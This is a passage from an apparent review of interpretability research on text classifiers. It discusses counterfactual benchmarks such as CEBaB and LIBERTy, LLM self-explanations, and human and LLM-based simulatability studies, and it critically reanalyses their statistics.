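| Concept changed | DeBERTa | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Equations |
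|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Violence: gender | 1.19 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Violence: age | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Violence: department | 0.60 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| CV: race | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| CV: gender | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| CV: age | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| CV: work experience | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
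| CV: certificates | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

They report that proprietary models are markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, and they suggest that developers reduced this sensitivity during post-training. GPT-4o reacts less than the fine-tuned models to gender and age in both datasets. But it is the only proprietary model in the study, and in the violence data it reacts to race more strongly than any other model and more strongly than the equations justify.

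A simpler explanation for the low scores is that the fine-tuned models learned the invented links between demographics and labels from examples, while GPT-4o never saw those examples. GPT-4o also reacts about as weakly to certificates as to gender, though nobody would train a model to ignore certificates. Testing whether the developers' training affected the scores would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

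In the violence equations, race influences the nurse's department, and GPT-4o is very sensitive to the department. Because the scores measure total effects, its high score for race could come entirely from the department. To test whether a model reacts to race itself, an auditor needs pairs of texts in which the department stays the same.

### Edits that change too much

Human editors sometimes change more than one thing. One CEBaB text, edited to make the ambience negative, reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Its partner, which should not mention the ambience, has "loved" instead of "hated". Most raters gave the first one star and the second five. The edit changed the customer's whole opinion, but the benchmark counts the difference as an effect of ambience.

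Abraham and colleagues have evidence that such cases are uncommon. In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the aspect had the intended value. For 176 edits they also had a second worker's version, and the ratings of most pairs differed by at most one star. This is reassuring for averages, but one star is a large error for a single review, since changing the ambience from bad to good shifts the rating by only 0.93 stars on average.

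Structural counterfactuals keep the unrelated concepts fixed, but the wording can still change in other ways. In one published pair of statements, the applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium, but the second statement also mentions leading teams and raising client engagement, which the first does not. A classifier that prefers the second statement may be responding to the leadership experience.

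The shared persona and template limit this drift, and 13 annotators rated the pairs' plausibility as an original and its counterfactual at 4.44 out of 5 on average. CVs scored lowest, at 4.07. Toker and colleagues mention that one could also write several counterfactuals for each change and average their effects. This would reduce the influence of chance wording, but it would not remove a consistent tendency in GPT-4o's edits, such as giving wealthier applicants more achievements.

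### Invented causes

LIBERTy's texts also depend on its designers' assumptions about which concepts affect which. Toker and colleagues argue that its equations don't need to describe the real world, because a faithful explanation has to describe the classifier, whose outputs on the two texts are real however the texts were produced.

This is a good answer to how a classifier treats a particular pair, but it is less convincing as support for a general ranking of explanation methods. Rewriting went from the best method to one of the worst when the source of the reference texts changed, so the ranking may change again on real CVs. The equations also determine what counts as the effect of gender, so a different assumption about education would give a different effect for the same classifier and applicant.

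### The text and the hidden state

Even a perfect pair of texts cannot identify which internal variable carried an effect. As with the sentiment neuron, several units may carry the same information. If units a and b always have the same value, a classifier that computes its label from a and one that computes it from b give identical outputs on all texts, edited or not. But the explanation "unit a caused the label" is true only of the first classifier.

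Edited texts can still show that a concept has the wrong name. If removing a direction named "service" has a large effect, but editing what the text says about service changes neither the direction's score nor the model's output, the name is probably wrong. Researchers can also combine the two kinds of test by patching only the direction being tested from the edited text into the original. If the full edit raises the positive score by 1.8 and the patch raises it by 0.6, the direction alone reproduces a third of the effect.

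Wu and colleagues instead trained a copy of a BERT classifier to keep each concept in a known place. Each of the four aspects has its own block of 192 numbers in one hidden state. When a review's service block is replaced with one from a review that praises the service, the copy is trained to give the same output as the original BERT gives when the first review is rewritten to praise the service. When they traced the influence of words through the noise block, "loud" had the strongest negative influence.

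The same block in the ordinary fine-tuned BERT showed no such pattern, so the training created the pattern. The separation isn't perfect, since the word "delicious" also influenced the service block. Like a concept bottleneck, the copy can explain its own decisions better than the original's. It classifies about as well, so it could replace the original.

Some researchers now use edited texts to check language models' explanations of their own decisions. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares a concept's causal effect on a model's answer with how often the model's explanations cite that concept as a cause. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), ten models classified texts and then edited them to change the labels they had assigned. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

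When the models first had to identify the key evidence for a label, their edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages people had marked as evidence, but changed the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues treat successful edits as evidence about a model's behaviour, not as direct access to its internal reasoning.

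## Do concept explanations help people predict a classifier?

Edited texts can show whether an explanation describes a classifier correctly, but people may still learn nothing from a correct explanation. Researchers usually test whether people learn by measuring simulatability, which is how much explanations help people predict the classifier's output. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the classifier's label, even when that label is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study that used pictures of birds, scores predicting the model's label separately from naming the right bird, because a person can recognise the bird and still fail to foresee the model's mistake.

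### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that isolates the effect of explanations. Its main version, called forward simulation, has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 texts with their true labels and the classifier's predictions.
2. They predict the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new texts.
3. They return to the first 16 texts, which now come with explanations.
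4. They predict the output for the same new texts as in step 2.

Participants never see explanations for the texts they predict, because many explanations would give the answer away. With a concept bottleneck, for example, a reader could work out the classifier's decision by adding up the listed contributions, without learning anything that helps predict its decision on the next review. Step 2 is needed because people also learn from examples without explanations. However, no group studied the 16 texts a second time without explanations, so extra practice could account for part of any gain.

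Hase and Bansal also chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A person who ignored the classifier and gave each text's true label would therefore predict its output only half the time. On all the film reviews in their test set, the same strategy would have worked 80.9% of the time, because that was the classifier's accuracy.

In a second version, counterfactual simulation, participants see a text, the classifier's prediction and an edited copy of the text, and they predict how the classifier will label the copy. They do this once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original prediction.

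### Small gains and wide uncertainty

The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 answers across 39 tests on film-review excerpts and records of people's incomes. None of the five methods used named latent concepts. The prototype method comes closest because it explains a label with a similar reference review, much as LACOAT explains one with a cluster of reviews. The table gives the results for film reviews, with both versions of the test combined.

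| Method | What participants saw | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Five words, weighted by a simple model fitted around the review | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | Words that make the same label very likely | +1.7 | −7.7 to +11.1 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | A similar reference review and important words | +3.7 | −6.0 to +13.4 | 4.45 |
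| Decision boundary | Step-by-step edits that flip the label | −1.9 | −15.2 to +11.3 | 3.85 |
| Composite | A combination of all four | +3.8 | −7.3 to +14.9 | 4.47 |

Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 62.7% of the classifier's labels. All five intervals for the change in accuracy include zero, but they also include gains of more than ten points, so the explanations may have been useless or quite helpful. There were only about four tests for each combination of method and dataset. Intervals narrow with the square root of the number of answers, so distinguishing a gain of four points from zero would take roughly six times as many answers.

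Two results in the study were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11.3 points (p = 0.014), and prototypes raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test on both datasets combined (p = 0.032). However, each result came from a set of ten comparisons, and neither would remain significant after correcting for that many.

The last column gives participants' ratings of whether the explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". LIME got the highest rating on film reviews but improved predictions by only one point. Hase and Bansal also compared each rating with whether the participant then predicted the edited text correctly. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in correct predictions. Ratings such as those annotators gave LACOAT's clusters therefore cannot replace a prediction test.

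In one example where the explanations fell short, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The edited copy replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the classifier labelled it negative. LIME's five words included all three replaced words, but each had a weight below 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91, so nothing in LIME's explanation suggested that changing them would flip the label. After seeing explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 participants predicted the flip.

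### Even faithful explanations may not help

When explanations don't help people predict a classifier, the explanations may be unfaithful or people may be unable to use them. Two studies from 2026 ruled out the first possibility by using systems whose decision rule was known.

In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), 200 people tried to predict the output of a sentiment classifier that adds up fixed scores for the words in a restaurant review. They first saw 20 examples, half of them classified wrongly, with highlighted words, a bar chart or no explanation. The format affected how predictable the classifier felt, but the study found no effect on how well people predicted it. Adding random noise to the classifier lowered their accuracy without changing how predictable it felt. People who trusted the classifier more tended to predict it less well.

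The explanations in this study accurately showed how strongly each word counted, but not whether it counted towards "positive" or "negative". For each format, only 25 participants had the interactive version and 25 did not, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied faithfulness directly. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. The AI's classification depended on whether a short stretch of the graph contained a peak or a valley. The explanation highlighted a stretch of the graph without showing whether it contained a peak or a valley, so participants could see it during the test without being given the answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

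| Overlap of the highlight with the relevant stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

More faithful highlights clearly helped people predict the classifier, although the difference between 100% and 85% faithfulness could be due to chance. But even with fully faithful highlights, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. People's reports of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they predicted. In the two least faithful conditions, where people did little better than guessing, 40% and 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully faithful condition.

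### Language models in place of people

Comparing many concept methods with human participants would be expensive. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead, running more than 24,000 experiments with GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars.

Such a model, called a simulator, first gets a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then gets 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts that come without explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's test, the classifier is wrong on half of the texts.

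Each concept is presented as the five words that activate it most. Its importance for a text is its activation times the gradient of the class score. In the invented review with praise for the acting, this product is 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8 for praise, −1.2 for the complaint about the plot and 0 for past tense. Dividing each by the sum of their absolute values, 3.0, gives 0.6, −0.4 and 0. The simulator would receive "++" for praise, "--" for the complaint and nothing for past tense.

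The researchers compared five ways of extracting concepts, along with single units and no explanation. COCKATIEL uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Singular value decomposition (SVD), like PCA, finds the directions that account for most of the hidden states' size or variation. One method ranks above another if it wins at least half of their matched comparisons.

| Method | Biographies (10 professions) | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Emotion in tweets | All |
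|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| ICA | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Single units | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| No explanation | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| PCA | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| SVD | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

NMF ranked first on every dataset, but it works only with classifiers whose hidden states have no negative entries. On the two film-review datasets, most concept methods ranked below giving no explanation. Two other simulators, both versions of Gemini 1.5, produced similar rankings on the biographies and tweets.

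The ranking of methods does not show how much explanations help. Poché and colleagues found no detectable difference between prompts with and without explanations when the prompts included the real class names. They suspected that the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", explanations clearly improved its predictions. They acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order.

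### Two shortcuts in the automated test

A follow-up by some of the same researchers makes that gain harder to interpret. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) broadly reproduced the ranking with newer simulators, then examined how the simulators got their answers.

With real class names, simulators that saw no examples or explanations matched the classifier on more than 70% of texts in several datasets. Half of the classifier's predictions are wrong, so even a simulator that matches every correct prediction must also match at least 40% of the errors to score 70%, since (100% + 40%)/2 = 70%. A simulator can therefore make many of the same mistakes as the classifier without seeing examples or explanations. On IMDB, the simulators gave the true label almost every time, whatever the prompt contained. Explicitly telling simulators to imitate another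 classifier generally lowered their scores.

The quality of the concepts often made no difference. In a test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described the dentist class by words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 71.2%. Explanations helped most when the labels were hard to tell apart, as with anger, annoyance and neutral.

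Hiding the class names creates a different shortcut. If an explanation links Class_0 to "surgery" and "hospital", the simulator can work out that Class_0 means "surgeon" and go back to classifying the biographies itself. In a test of this shortcut, explanations whose only concepts were the class names beat every real concept method, although they contain no information about how the classifier works.

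Decoding the names helps more when there are more classes. With ten professions, random guessing would match the classifier on 10% of texts, while always giving the true profession would match it on 50%. With two sentiment labels, both would match it on 50%. This may be one reason explanations did relatively badly on film reviews in the original ranking.

The simulators in the follow-up had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so larger models might make better use of explanations. For now, an automated ranking can help researchers choose which methods to test with people, as long as they include the class-name explanations as a control.

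### Training concepts to be easier to understand

Sun and colleagues, who ran the odd-one-out test on COCKATIEL's concepts, also built ECO-Concept, a classifier that uses language models during training to make its concepts clearer. It learns 20 concepts without concept labels. For each word of a text, the classifier divides attention among the concepts, and a concept's activation is the attention it receives over all the words. A linear layer computes the label from the 20 activations alone.

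After a first round of training, GPT-4o summarises each concept from the texts that activate it most. GPT-4o-mini then reads the summary and marks the words it applies to in other texts. Training continues with an added penalty for each concept,

β × [(a₁ − s₁)² + (a₂ − s₂)² + …],

where aₗ is the concept's attention to word l, sₗ is the mark from 0 to 1, and β is larger for concepts that matter more to the classifier. Suppose the summary is "appearance of the beer" and the marks for "golden", "yellow" and "refreshing" are 1, 1 and 0. Attention of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 costs 0.14β, while attention of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 costs 2.26β. If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, all its marks become zero, which pushes the classifier to stop using it.

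The researchers tested ECO-Concept on restaurant, beer and hotel reviews, IMDB, AG News, fake news on Twitter, and the purposes of citations in scientific papers. It matched or slightly exceeded an ordinary RoBERTa classifier's accuracy on all seven. In the odd-one-out test, participants were right 70% to 90% of the time with ECO-Concept, depending on the task, and did worse with each of the three other methods. This test measures whether people recognise a concept, as does one in *ConEx* (2026) that asked people to match highlighted image concepts with candidate explanations. Neither measures whether people can predict the model's output.

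Sun and colleagues also ran a prediction test on beer reviews and news. ProtoTEx, one of the methods in the table, is a classifier that compares texts with learned prototypes.

| Explanation | Beer reviews: correct predictions (%) | News: correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3 | 78.3 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0 | 78.3 |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7 | 83.3 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3 | 86.7 |

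These gains are much larger than Hase and Bansal's, but the test was much easier. Participants saw an explanation of the same text whose label they had to predict, including how much each concept contributed to each class. They could read the answer from the explanation, so the results show that people understood the display, not that they could predict the label of another review. The texts were also not balanced between correct and incorrect predictions. Each classifier was right on 80% to 90% of them, so participants could do well by giving the true label.

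ECO-Concept's lead over COCKATIEL is also tiny. With 20 texts per dataset and three answers per text, it amounts to one more correct answer on beer reviews and two more on news. Sun and colleagues conclude that their explanations increase trust, but average confidence on beer reviews was slightly lower with them (4.45) than without an explanation (4.52).

### Four uses of an explanation

Predicting outputs is only one reason to want an explanation. If a classifier labels every review that mentions subtitles "negative", someone who knows this can predict its output for the next such review. But they must also notice that the review is favourable to catch a wrong prediction. Someone looking for the spurious cue must spot the role of subtitles without being told to look for it. A reviewer contesting the label of their own review must show that the label would have been different without the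 mention of subtitles.

The evidence on whether concept explanations help predict a classifier's outputs comes from tests with language models and from a human test that showed participants the answer. A stronger test would give people concept explanations in Hase and Bansal's four-step design.

Most tests of whether people catch a classifier's wrong predictions have used explanations other than concepts. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of 50 reviews after seeing a RoBERTa classifier's prediction and confidence, with or without highlighted words. This design can show whether highlights help people reject wrong predictions. Measuring only how often people agree with an AI would not show this, because they may also accept its mistakes. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people judged the political leaning of news articles before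 and after seeing an AI's label with a brief or a detailed explanation. Agreement with the AI rose from 63.4% to 68.3% in one group and from 59.1% to 75.3% in the other, but the difference between the groups' final rates could be due to chance.

Concept explanations show promise for revealing spurious cues. For example, a sparse-autoencoder feature revealed a shortcut based on full stops, though the people examining the features were experienced researchers. A controlled experiment would plant a cue in the training data and compare how many people find it with and without concept explanations. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites a related study that tested whether explanations help people identify the better of two models.

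Contesting a decision requires a way to change it. Researchers have corrected the scores of concept bottlenecks and measured the effect on accuracy, but the corrections came from reference labels, not from objections by people affected by the decisions. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people reviewed a classifier that assigned textbook passages to history or computer science and showed them its five most influential words. The study compared people who gave feedback with people who did not, focusing on how accurate and trustworthy they thought the system was. A test of whether people can contest decisions would count how many wrong decisions they overturned and how many correct ones they overturned by mistake.
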